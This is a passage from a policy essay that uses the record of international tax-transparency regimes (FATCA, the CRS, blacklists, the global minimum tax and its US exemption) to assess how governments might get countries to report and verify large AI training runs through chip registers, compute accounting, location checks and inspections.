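Reporting their customers would have broken secrecy laws at home, so many banks had a strong reason to ask their governments to change those laws. More than 100 governments reached agreements with the United States, most of which let banks report to their own tax authority. Once a haven had agreed to share account data with the United States, it was harder to argue that it could not do so with other countries, such as France. EU law also required a member state that cooperated more widely with an outside country to offer the same cooperation to other members. Luxembourg had resisted automatic exchange for years, but announced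 in April 2013 that it would begin in 2015.

Banks faced other pressures besides withholding. Leaks embarrassed several, and American prosecutors pursued others. Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest private bank, pleaded guilty in January 2013 to helping Americans evade tax and then closed. It is hard to say how much each pressure contributed, but all of them worked by threatening a bank's access to the American financial system.

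### What blacklists changed

The G20 had no payments it could withhold, so it relied mainly on reputation. When its leaders threatened the havens with sanctions in April 2009, the OECD published a list that put four countries (Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay) in the worst category because they had not committed to sharing information. All four committed within a week. But havens could leave the list by signing 12 treaties, even with other havens.

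After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, financial centres came under pressure to start it by 2018. Panama refused until May 2016, after journalists had published the Panama Papers in April and the G20 had asked for criteria for a new blacklist. The criteria were not very demanding, since a country had to meet only two of the three, and by mid-2017 only Trinidad and Tobago failed them.

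The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has more experience with lists. It keeps a short blacklist and a longer grey list of countries that have promised to correct weaknesses in their controls. Its assessors look at 11 outcomes as well as a country's laws. The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks often check payments from listed countries more closely, which makes the payments slower and more expensive.

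Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries, partly because banks and investors reacted to the list. The problems that get a country listed could also deter investors, so the listing may not have caused all of the drop in capital.

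Pressure on havens may have changed practice as well as laws. In the experiment with anonymous companies, company-formation firms in havens asked for identification more often than firms in the OECD countries that had criticised the havens.

The European Union published its own tax blacklist of 17 jurisdictions in December 2017. Finance ministers removed eight of them the next month after they promised reforms. Jersey and Guernsey stayed off the list by passing laws that required certain companies to have real staff and premises. The EU listed Bermuda in March 2019 because its version of these rules fell short, and removed it two months later after Bermuda amended them.

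Large countries have had less to fear from blacklists. The EU does not assess its own members and has never listed the United States, although the United States does not take part in the CRS. It has listed the American territories of Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. It did list Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia was still listed more than two years later.

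### How the minimum tax works

A blacklist depends on other countries being willing to punish the country on it. The global minimum tax gives them money for doing so. For each country where a large multinational operates, the calculation is:

**top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − substance allowance)**

A group's effective tax rate in a country is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. The substance allowance is a percentage of the group's payroll and of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, in that country. It exempts part of the profit from real activity from the minimum tax, but not profit that exists only on paper.

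Suppose a group earns a profit of 100 in a haven, pays tax of 5 and has an allowance of 20. Its effective rate is 5%, so the top-up rate is 10%. This rate applies to the 80 of profit left after the allowance, so the top-up tax is 8 and the group pays 13 in total. If it had no staff or buildings in the haven, it would have no allowance, so the top-up would be 10 and the total would be 15.

Three kinds of country may collect the 8, in this order:

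1. The haven itself, if it has adopted a domestic top-up tax.
2. The country of the group's ultimate parent, under the income inclusion rule.
3. Other countries where the group operates, under the undertaxed profits rule, which Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) describes as a backstop. They share the money according to how many of the group's staff and tangible assets each has.

If the haven and the parent's country both declined to collect, and France had three-quarters of the relevant staff and assets and Spain the rest, France would collect 6 and Spain 2. The haven's choices look like this:

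| | Haven receives | Other countries receive | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Haven leaves the top-up to others | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Haven collects the top-up | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the haven cannot save the group any money by keeping its tax low. It can only decide who receives the 8. The haven does not have to agree that tax competition is wrong or sign anything.

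Havens have responded in line with this reasoning. Bermuda had no corporate income tax before 2025 and now charges large multinationals 15%. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes *Financial Times* reporting that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were moving out because of the higher tax, though he has an interest in saying so. Ireland, whose ordinary rate is 12.5%, expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

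The rules apply only to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, so a haven can still compete for smaller ones. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models this and finds that havens charge large groups 15% and small ones less, as Ireland and Switzerland have done. In the model, other countries gain and the havens lose compared with a world without the minimum tax. The windfalls in Guernsey and Ireland are compatible with this result, because a haven may collect more now and still lose business later.

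### Revenue, rates and profit shifting

Leigh Thomas of Reuters reported that more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the minimum tax rules by July 2026. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026) puts the number at about 55. Either figure is less than half of the 147 members of the group that negotiates the rules.

The best evidence so far on the minimum tax's effects comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper. It compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below, before and after the tax began in 2024. According to Michel, the effective tax rate of the larger groups rose by about 1.7 percentage points relative to that of the smaller ones. From this, the OECD estimated that governments collected an extra €79–109 billion in the first year, or 2.4–3.4% of all corporate income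 tax. It found no clear effect on investment or jobs.

A group with revenue of €800 million may react differently from one the size of Apple, so the worldwide revenue figure is less certain than the result near the threshold. The study also covers a year when much of the system was not yet running. Most countries with the backstop started it in 2025 or later, as did Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda with their own taxes.

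The OECD (2026) also used a model to estimate the effects once companies have had time to adjust:

- Effective tax rates would be 2.8–3.7 percentage points higher on average than without the minimum tax, and 5.5–6.9 points higher in investment hubs.
- The differences in tax rates between countries would shrink by 19–25%.
- Profit shifting would fall by 22.6–44.6%.
- Revenue from corporate income tax would rise by 3.2–5.4%.

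The profit-shifting figure is therefore a forecast, unlike the measured rise in tax rates, and the OECD's forecasts have been falling. *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024) forecast that shifted profits would fall by around half and revenue would rise by 6.5–8.1%. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes the falling forecasts to old data that overstated profit shifting and an assumption that nearly every country would join. He also thinks it is too early to say that investment has not suffered. Applying other research to the 1.7-point rise in tax rates, he expects investment to fall by about 8%.

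Michel's other argument, which is more relevant to AI, is that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global agreement. He bases this on the finding that tax rates rose most among groups whose parent's country had adopted the income inclusion rule. But a country that acted alone would give its companies a reason to move their headquarters. The backstop weakens that incentive, because other countries can collect the tax wherever the parent moves.

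### Giving the tax back

A haven that collects the top-up tax can return some of it through subsidies. The rules are lenient towards certain refundable tax credits, which a company receives in cash if it owes too little tax to use them. These credits count as income rather than as a reduction in tax.

Suppose a country charges 15 in tax on a profit of 100 and gives the group a credit of 10. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the effective rate would be 5% and the top-up would be 8, as before. If it counts as income, the tax is still 15 but the profit rises to 110, so the effective rate is 13.6%. With the same allowance of 20, the top-up is only about 1.2, and the group keeps about 8.8 of the credit.

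More loopholes have appeared since the EU Tax Observatory blamed earlier ones for halving the minimum tax's expected revenue. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton notes that the January 2026 package added a safe harbour, or simplified exemption, for tax incentives linked to real activity. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies that comply with the rules but restructure around them. Countries may end up competing by offering subsidies instead of lower tax rates. Subsidies can require real investment, such as building a factory, but they still cost governments money.

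### The American exemption

The United States helped negotiate the minimum tax but never adopted it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the country. Congress then considered a tax bill whose section 899 would have raised taxes on the American income of investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. Section 899 made much the same threat as FATCA, but to stop other countries from enforcing an agreement.

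On 28 June 2025 the G7 countries announced an understanding that American-owned groups would be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the backstop. By then Congress had agreed to drop section 899. On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the wider negotiating group agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement that puts the exemption into effect. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

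American groups still owe any top-up tax that the low-tax country itself charges, as Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package* explains, so Guernsey or Ireland can go on taxing them. But these countries now have less reason to do so. If they don't collect an American group's top-up tax, France and Spain no longer can, and a low tax rate can again save the group money.

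How much it saves depends on the American rules, which combine a group's foreign profits across countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 in a haven, taxed at 5%, and 100 in Germany, taxed at 30%. Its average rate is 17.5%, so it may owe nothing more at home. The global minimum tax is calculated separately for each country, so it would add a top-up on the haven profit. The FACT Coalition, an American organization that campaigns for tax transparency, argues that this blending leaves American companies more room to use havens.

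The exemption covers financial years starting from 1 January 2026, and the accountancy network RSM reported that only the United States qualified at the start. The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies under EU rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Other countries have to change their laws, and Bloomberg Government's *US Carve-Out From Global Tax Deal Creates Accounting Headaches* (2026) predicts that this will take several years. The negotiating countries will review the arrangement by 2029.

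Supporters say little has been lost. Pinner (2026) reports in *Global Min. Tax Remains Robust After US Deal, OECD Says* that OECD officials rejected the idea that the United States had been carved out. Michel points out that the United States has taxed its companies' low-taxed foreign profits since 2017. When the OECD removed American groups from its sample, the estimated effect of the minimum tax rose, which he takes as a sign that those groups were already paying more.

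Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network complained in January that the OECD had not said how much tax the exemption would cost. RegFollower, which reports his criticism, adds that no public record shows who supported the exemption. The network estimates that Germany already loses $16 billion a year and France $14 billion to tax abuse by American companies, but these figures do not measure the cost of the exemption. According to EY (2026), the OECD's July forecasts allow for the exemption and still show gains for every group of countries.

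### What could play the part of the top-up in AI

No compute exchange exists yet, so no government can penalise another for staying out of one. The published proposals rely on denying something to countries that do not take part.

One option is for a country to ban the sale of a model unless the government overseeing its training has passed on a compute report. Some of the legal powers needed already exist, since the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market if its provider breaks the AI Act.

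Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of large training runs. Belfield thinks chips are better suited to this than nuclear materials, because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

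*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would license large training runs (the paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP), the developers behind them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers that trained frontier models. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

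Aviation already works this way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines but imposes no penalties itself. The United States can ban a country's airlines if its supervision falls short, so countries whose airlines want to fly there have a strong reason to meet the agency's standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

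### Models that never reach a market

A ban on sales to customers abroad does little to a developer that keeps its model for its own use, such as research or writing software.

The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose is broader, covering any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain, but it would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an unreported model to design a car part. A better version would make a whole corporate group's market access depend on reporting all of its large runs, including those for internal models. A company with €2 billion of sales in Europe would then risk all of those sales by hiding one run. The rule would not affect a developer with no sales there.

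Refusing to supply chips works regardless of what the developer does with its model, but only before the chips are delivered. A developer that already had 29,000 chips could keep training models above the American threshold without buying more. The threat of refusal would become stronger as those chips aged and competitors bought faster ones, but that could take several years. FATCA's withholding acts faster because banks receive American payments all the time.

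Certification fits internal models best, because the licence applies to the training run and the data centre, whether or not anyone sells the result. But it depends on the home government looking for unlicensed runs. A government that benefited from a secret model would have little reason to look, and foreign governments might never learn of the run.

### No tax to collect

A country that enforces the minimum tax collects revenue by doing so. In the example, France collects 6 if the haven does nothing. If France refused to admit an AI model from a country outside the exchange, it would collect nothing, and French companies would lose a useful product. A chip seller that turned away an order for 29,000 chips would lose about $870 million of revenue. Every country would prefer that others take these losses.

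Trager and colleagues try to solve this by making enforcement a condition of certification. If Brazil kept buying from an uncertified country, it would risk losing its own certificate and therefore Brazilian companies' access to other members' markets. Ignoring the rules would then take more political effort than following them. They acknowledge that if one important market left, others might follow, and the system could weaken or collapse.

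Governments could also raise revenue by charging a fee on large training runs. As with the minimum tax, the country hosting the chips would have the first right to collect it, followed by the country of the developer's ultimate parent and then the countries where the developer sold its models. Officials would need to know the training compute to calculate the bill. Nobody has proposed such a fee in the sources considered so far. A 1% fee on the $139 million rental from the earlier example would raise $1.4 million, and 20 such runs a year would raise $28 million worldwide. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax, so the fee would give a government much less reason to cooperate. A higher fee would strengthen that incentive but also give developers more reason to hide their runs.

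An exchange of compute reports has one advantage over the minimum tax, which a haven can undo by handing the money back to companies. If a country reported every large training run and compensated developers with cheap electricity, other governments would still have the information they wanted.

### When the host is a great power

Small countries with few alternatives have quickly given in to pressure over both banking and chips. Soon after the United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips in November 2026, Malaysia said its data centres would have to comply. A rule cutting off chips to countries outside a compute exchange would probably persuade most host countries of that size to join.

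But most of the largest training runs take place in the United States and China, and the tax record gives little reason to expect that anyone could force either country to report. The United States stayed out of the CRS, escaped the EU's blacklist and obtained an exemption from the minimum tax. Other countries had a legal right to collect that tax from American companies but agreed not to.

Denying chips to the United States would be harder still, because American companies design most of the leading ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory apply pressure, since a Taiwanese company manufactures these chips on a Dutch company's machines, but both countries rely on the United States for military protection and are unlikely to try. The EU could threaten American developers' access to its market, but section 899 suggests how the United States might retaliate.

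A threat to cut off chips has little force against China because the United States already denies it the most advanced ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Chinese orders had been scarce because the country was building its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for reports, but that offer becomes less attractive as China produces more chips that work well enough.

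Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers agreed on nuclear inspections partly because all of them wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas their interests in AI diverge more. One power might use an inspection body to learn what another's companies can do. The powers do share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller actors. That could lead the United States and China to impose reporting on everyone else, which would leave most of the largest runs unreported.

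The remaining motive is reciprocity. The United States and China might each report their own training runs in order to learn about the other's. FATCA was lopsided because the United States could demand bank data without sending equivalent data back, but neither country has that kind of power over the other in AI.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. They discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

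At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the Americans preferred the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. It is unclear whether the dialogue met by the end of November.

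The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, amid friction over the new American chip restrictions (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Another meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

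None of the announced agreements requires either country to report a training run. Like the exchange of tax information on request, the incident channel is useful only once a government knows that something has happened and decides to raise it.

It could still become a place to send notices of large runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests. Each wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. Neither collected money from the agreement, and no third country forced them into it. But both could detect launches from space, so each would have known if the other had failed to give notice. A training run inside an ordinary-looking data centre is much harder to detect.

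## Checking whether reports are true

Under the CRS, the government that loses money from a false report is usually not the one that could catch it. If a bank in the Bahamas leaves out a Danish customer, Denmark loses the tax, but only the Bahamian authorities can inspect the bank. Inspections cost them money, and strict ones may drive customers to another haven. Boas and colleagues found signs of this problem in Denmark, where nearly 30% of the reports due on one group of account holders apparently never arrived.

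A country that hosts data centres would have similar incentives. If Norway had to check reports on foreign developers for the benefit of France and Brazil, its officials would do the work and its data centres might lose those developers as customers.

### Governments that inspect one another

The Global Forum tries to correct this through peer reviews. One part of a review examines whether a country's laws require every kind of financial institution to report, allow only the exemptions that the standard permits, and let officials punish false statements. The other part examines whether, in practice, officials check that banks report fully and accurately, and whether the data reach other countries on time.

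In the review round that began in 2023, two officials from other member countries and one Global Forum staff member visit each country for several days. They meet tax officials, financial regulators and representatives of banks, insurers, trustees and fund managers. Governments that receive the country's data also comment on that data every year. A group of 30 members then questions the assessors, hears the country's side and approves a report with a provisional rating.

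In the results the OECD published in December 2025, jurisdictions did better on their laws than in practice. Of 118 jurisdictions, 73 had laws that fully met the standard, 41 needed to improve theirs and four failed. In practice, 68 of 108 jurisdictions were "On Track", 19 were "Partially Compliant" and 21 were "Non-Compliant", so 37% fell short. Most of the ratings for practice date from 2022. New ones were due in 2026, but the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings* lists the December 2025 results as the latest.

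Ten of the 21 non-compliant jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Belize and the Seychelles, have laws that the Global Forum now considers fully in place. The most serious problem in practice was weak enforcement. Many tax authorities had checked that the banks on their lists were filing reports but had done little to check that the reports were complete and accurate.

A good rating also means only that reviewers found that a country applies the standard. The Isle of Man is rated "On Track", although the standard did not require the bank there whose files leaked to report most of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The reviewers do not rate what a country does with the data it receives, so South Africa's failure to compare foreign reports with tax returns would not lower its rating.

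The reviews seem to have led to more checking. Since 2022 governments have examined the written procedures of more than 35,000 financial institutions and carried out over 2,400 in-depth reviews, usually with a visit. In one country, auditors get a list of all the accounts at an institution, choose a sample and compare the paperwork with what the institution reported. Governments found about 1.9 million accounts that institutions had reported wrongly or not at all for 2022, more than 1% of all reported accounts. They have also imposed over 4,400 penalties. These figures come from the governments under review, and nobody knows how many errors their inspectors missed.

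### Money returning to Norway

It would be useful to know whether account holders notice any of this. In *Lost in Information*, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023) used the peer reviews to score each haven on its laws, its communication with banks, its checks on banks' reports and its penalties. They combined these scores with Norwegian records of cross-border bank transfers, which show where a foreign account is and where its direct owner is based.

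Alstadsæter and colleagues looked at transfers from 41 havens to Norwegian companies between 2014 and 2018, because wealthy Norwegians often hold their money through companies. Some transfers came from accounts whose direct owner was in a different haven from the bank, such as a Cayman Islands company's Swiss account. The CRS exposes this way of hiding money. They compared these transfers with ones from accounts whose direct owner was in the same haven as the bank. Those transfers were mostly related to trade, and the CRS should not have affected them.

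After banks in a haven began collecting CRS data, the value of the first kind of transfer rose by 63% relative to the second. In havens with strong enforcement, the rise was 73%. In the others it was about 10%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The quality of a haven's laws made much less difference than its enforcement, which fits the poor ratings that countries with good laws received for their practice.

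In this result, "strong enforcement" means a high score for communication, such as meetings with banks and conferences for accountants. Alstadsæter and colleagues used those scores because inspections and penalties mostly came a year or so later. The study therefore shows that money came back from havens that had explained the rules to their banks, but not that fines or audits brought it back.

The contrast between a 73% rise and no rise is also less certain than those figures suggest. Only 211 of the 2,211 observations of suspect transfers came from havens with weak communication. The published margins of error imply a rise of between 6% and 183% for the strong group, and between a fall of 9% and a rise of 33% for the weak group, so the two ranges overlap. Richer havens also communicated more, but the difference between the strong and weak groups remained when Alstadsæter and colleagues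 looked only at poorer havens.

A second test compared the countries that receive the data. Deposits in havens fell by 26% on average once the CRS applied to them. The fall was almost twice as large for residents of countries where most people file tax returns electronically. Depositors, or their advisers, may have guessed that a tax office still working on paper would make little use of a foreign bank's report.

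### Leaks and advisers who must talk

Leaks, such as those from the Isle of Man bank and HSBC, can reveal what neither the bank nor its supervisor reported. But governments cannot count on leaks, and a bank whose files leak may not be typical of other banks.

Some countries therefore require the people who design tax schemes to disclose them. The United States began doing so in 1984. The rules usually define a reportable scheme by its "hallmarks" (Bob Michel and colleagues, *Indicator deep dive*, Tax Justice Network, 2026). One hallmark is that the client has to keep the scheme secret, and another is that the adviser's fee depends on the tax saved. A tax authority can learn how a scheme works and who is using it from these disclosures. Under the British rules, advisers reported more than 3,000 transactions in seven years, and the government changed the law in response to almost 600 of them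 (Casi, Mardan and Muddasani, *So close and yet so far*, 2022).

The European Union adopted disclosure rules in 2018, and its members share what they learn. Most members capped the fine for failing to disclose at less than €100,000, but Spain linked it to the value of the transaction or the adviser's fee. In France, professional secrecy excused financial institutions from reporting on their clients. Casi, Mardan and Muddasani studied bank deposits from 2017 to 2019 and found that foreign deposits fell by about 16% in Spain and rose by about 30% in France.

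Casi, Mardan and Muddasani conclude that tax evaders moved from a country where disclosure was likely to one where it was not. This is plausible, but each result rests on a single country, and the data end before the first disclosures were due. They also interpret an 11% rise in EU residents' deposits across the EU as a sign that the rules worked, although they treat a rise for France as evasion.

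Bob Michel and colleagues report in the 2026 update of the network's Corporate Tax Haven Index that mandatory disclosure is declining. The OECD recommended it in 2015 only as a best practice, and few countries outside the EU adopted it. Britain, by contrast, has moved to strengthen enforcement. A bill to let the tax authority fine advisers directly, instead of asking a tribunal first, was introduced in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*.

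Governments could ask the same of brokers and law firms that arrange large purchases and rentals of AI chips. A suitable hallmark might be a contract that forbids the compute provider from keeping usage records. Lawyers would probably claim professional secrecy, and the French result suggests that a broad exemption on that ground would defeat the purpose.

### Accounting for 100,000 chips

A training run, unlike a hidden bank balance, needs physical equipment, so a regulator can estimate how much computing a site could have done and compare that estimate with what the operator declared.

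Suppose a site has 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. At 40% utilisation, over 100 days, they can perform:

**100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP**

If the operator declares one training run of 10^26 FLOP, the run explains 29% of this capacity. The operator then has to account for the other 71%. It is easier to do this in chip-hours, of which there were 240 million. An operator might submit something like this:

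| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 69 | 29% |
| Serving finished models to customers | 111 | 46% |
| Experiments | 34 | 14% |
| Repairs and idle time | 19 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 7 | 3% |
| Total | 240 | 100% |

The regulator could compare the second line with customers' bills and the fourth with repair logs. Experiments are harder to confirm because nobody outside the company pays for them.

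An unexplained 3%, or 7 million chip-hours, is enough for a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. A run at the American threshold would leave a gap ten times as large. At a site this big, the method can therefore reveal a very large undeclared run, but it can rule out a smaller one only if the records are extremely accurate. At a site with 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take up 29% of the capacity and be much easier to notice.

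A wrong estimate of utilisation can cause a false alarm. If the declared run reached only 30% utilisation, it took 93 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. The 24 million difference is more than three times the unexplained gap, and an honest operator could easily have given the regulator an estimate that was ten points too high.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into three parts. Governments would need to confirm that declared work was what the developer said it was, that known data centres had no unexplained use, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. The account of the 100,000 chips deals only with unexplained use, and it depends on knowing that there really are 100,000 chips.

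### Registers and location checks

A chip register would list serial numbers, owners and sites. None exists for AI chips, though *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security create one. The bureau already has licence applications and export filings, but these show what sellers shipped, not where the chips are today. Only certain approved foreign data centres have to keep inventory logs and report to the bureau twice a year.

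A register would produce many harmless mismatches, because operators replace broken chips. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, though other sites could differ a lot because the rate is based on only about five replacements a year. In 100 days, 450 chips would perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations, so a regulator looking for training runs above 10^25 operations could ignore a gap of that size.

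Avellar and Grunewald also suggest testing the register by asking owners to send in randomly selected chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby American embassy or consulate, and would get it back after officials had checked the serial number. If some of the registered chips are elsewhere:

**chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)**

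If 29,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, ten requests would have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 2,900 were missing, the bureau would need about 100 requests for a 95% chance. A late courier would cause a false alarm, so a missed deadline should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip answers with a code that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

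**greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also delays replies. Researchers have built a simple version of this check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The check works only once the chips are running in a data centre, and it doesn't show what they are computing.

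The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some check of this kind on exported American chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

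### Power and satellite images

Registers and location checks cover chips that the regulator already knows about. Satellite images, which governments can already buy, can help find undeclared sites. The 100,000 chips in the example draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size usually has large cooling equipment and a substation beside it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence, since they cannot show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

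An electricity meter shows when a site is busy. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, in which sensors would measure the power going to the chips and analysts would compare the readings with what the declared work should have used. This method is still being researched, and engineers would have to build secure sensors and learn to predict the power use of a particular job much more accurately. Until then, a reading 10% higher than predicted might result from an undeclared run, a hot week or unusually high customer demand.

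### Visits to the site

Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says they can be deployed now. It reports that Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), thought inspections needed some further research but no breakthroughs. In the visit Avellar and Grunewald describe, inspectors would first study the licence, the inventory and a plan of the building. They would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, confirm that the equipment works and photograph it.

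This would establish that the chips are where the owner says they are, but not what they had been used to compute. Inspectors would also find innocent discrepancies wherever an inventory was out of date, and they can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that the scheme included deceiving inspectors.

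Inspections need many staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to carry out its existing checks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not think this would be enough. They propose using location checks routinely, following up anomalies by video and keeping site visits for the most suspicious cases.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military use (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). In the 1980s it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now plans its inspections around everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. A compute inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would similarly risk missing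 secret ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists challenge inspections among its mechanisms. In arms control, these are visits that one member can demand to a site in another.

The American bill is weaker on this point. It would accept "periodic" audits as one of several security measures. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word does not require inspectors to come at random or at short notice.

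### Records of what the chips did

To confirm what a site computed, a regulator needs records made during the work. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep enough information about the training run for inspectors to check later whether the run produced those weights.

Baker and colleagues consider several related methods. Security features in the chips could log what the chips run, and some chips already have basic versions. Devices attached to the network cables could record the data that chips exchange. A small cluster that both sides trust could then repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record the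 traffic for later checks. The device is only a design so far, and it would not help find undeclared chips.

These records could show what a chip count cannot, such as whether a job described as "experiments" was one long training run. They also create a new source of false alarms, because two runs of the same program can give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated. Chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The comparison therefore has to allow for small differences, and researchers are still working out how large a difference to accept.

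Developers and governments would also worry that the equipment could copy their models. Baker and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to very large jobs and having both sides examine the devices before use. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. They think the chip and network methods need a lot more research before they could be relied on against a determined government.

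### Employees who know

Whistleblowing could start much sooner, since it needs a secure channel and legal protection but no new hardware. Baker and colleagues count it as a separate layer of verification, alongside staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. An international version of California's protection for employees would have to protect people from their own governments as well as their employers, which might mean offering them residence in another country.

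An employee can reveal things that no meter records, such as the purpose of a run or an instruction to leave it out of a report. Employees can also be mistaken. For example, an engineer who sees 29,000 chips working on an unfamiliar project may not know that the company has declared it, though a regulator could quickly check a list of declared runs. Nobody knows how many violations a whistleblower programme would uncover. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company, as it does when a firm under-reports wages.

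Intelligence agencies can investigate without another country's permission. But other members may not believe a government that accuses a rival on secret evidence, and publishing the evidence could expose the source.

### One alarm is weak evidence

Because few operators would be hiding anything, even an accurate check would mostly flag honest ones. Suppose a regulator checks 200 sites, two of which have hidden runs. Suppose also that the check flags 90% of the sites with a hidden run and 5% of the others:

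**true alarms = 2 × 90% = 1.8**

**false alarms = 198 × 5% = 9.9**

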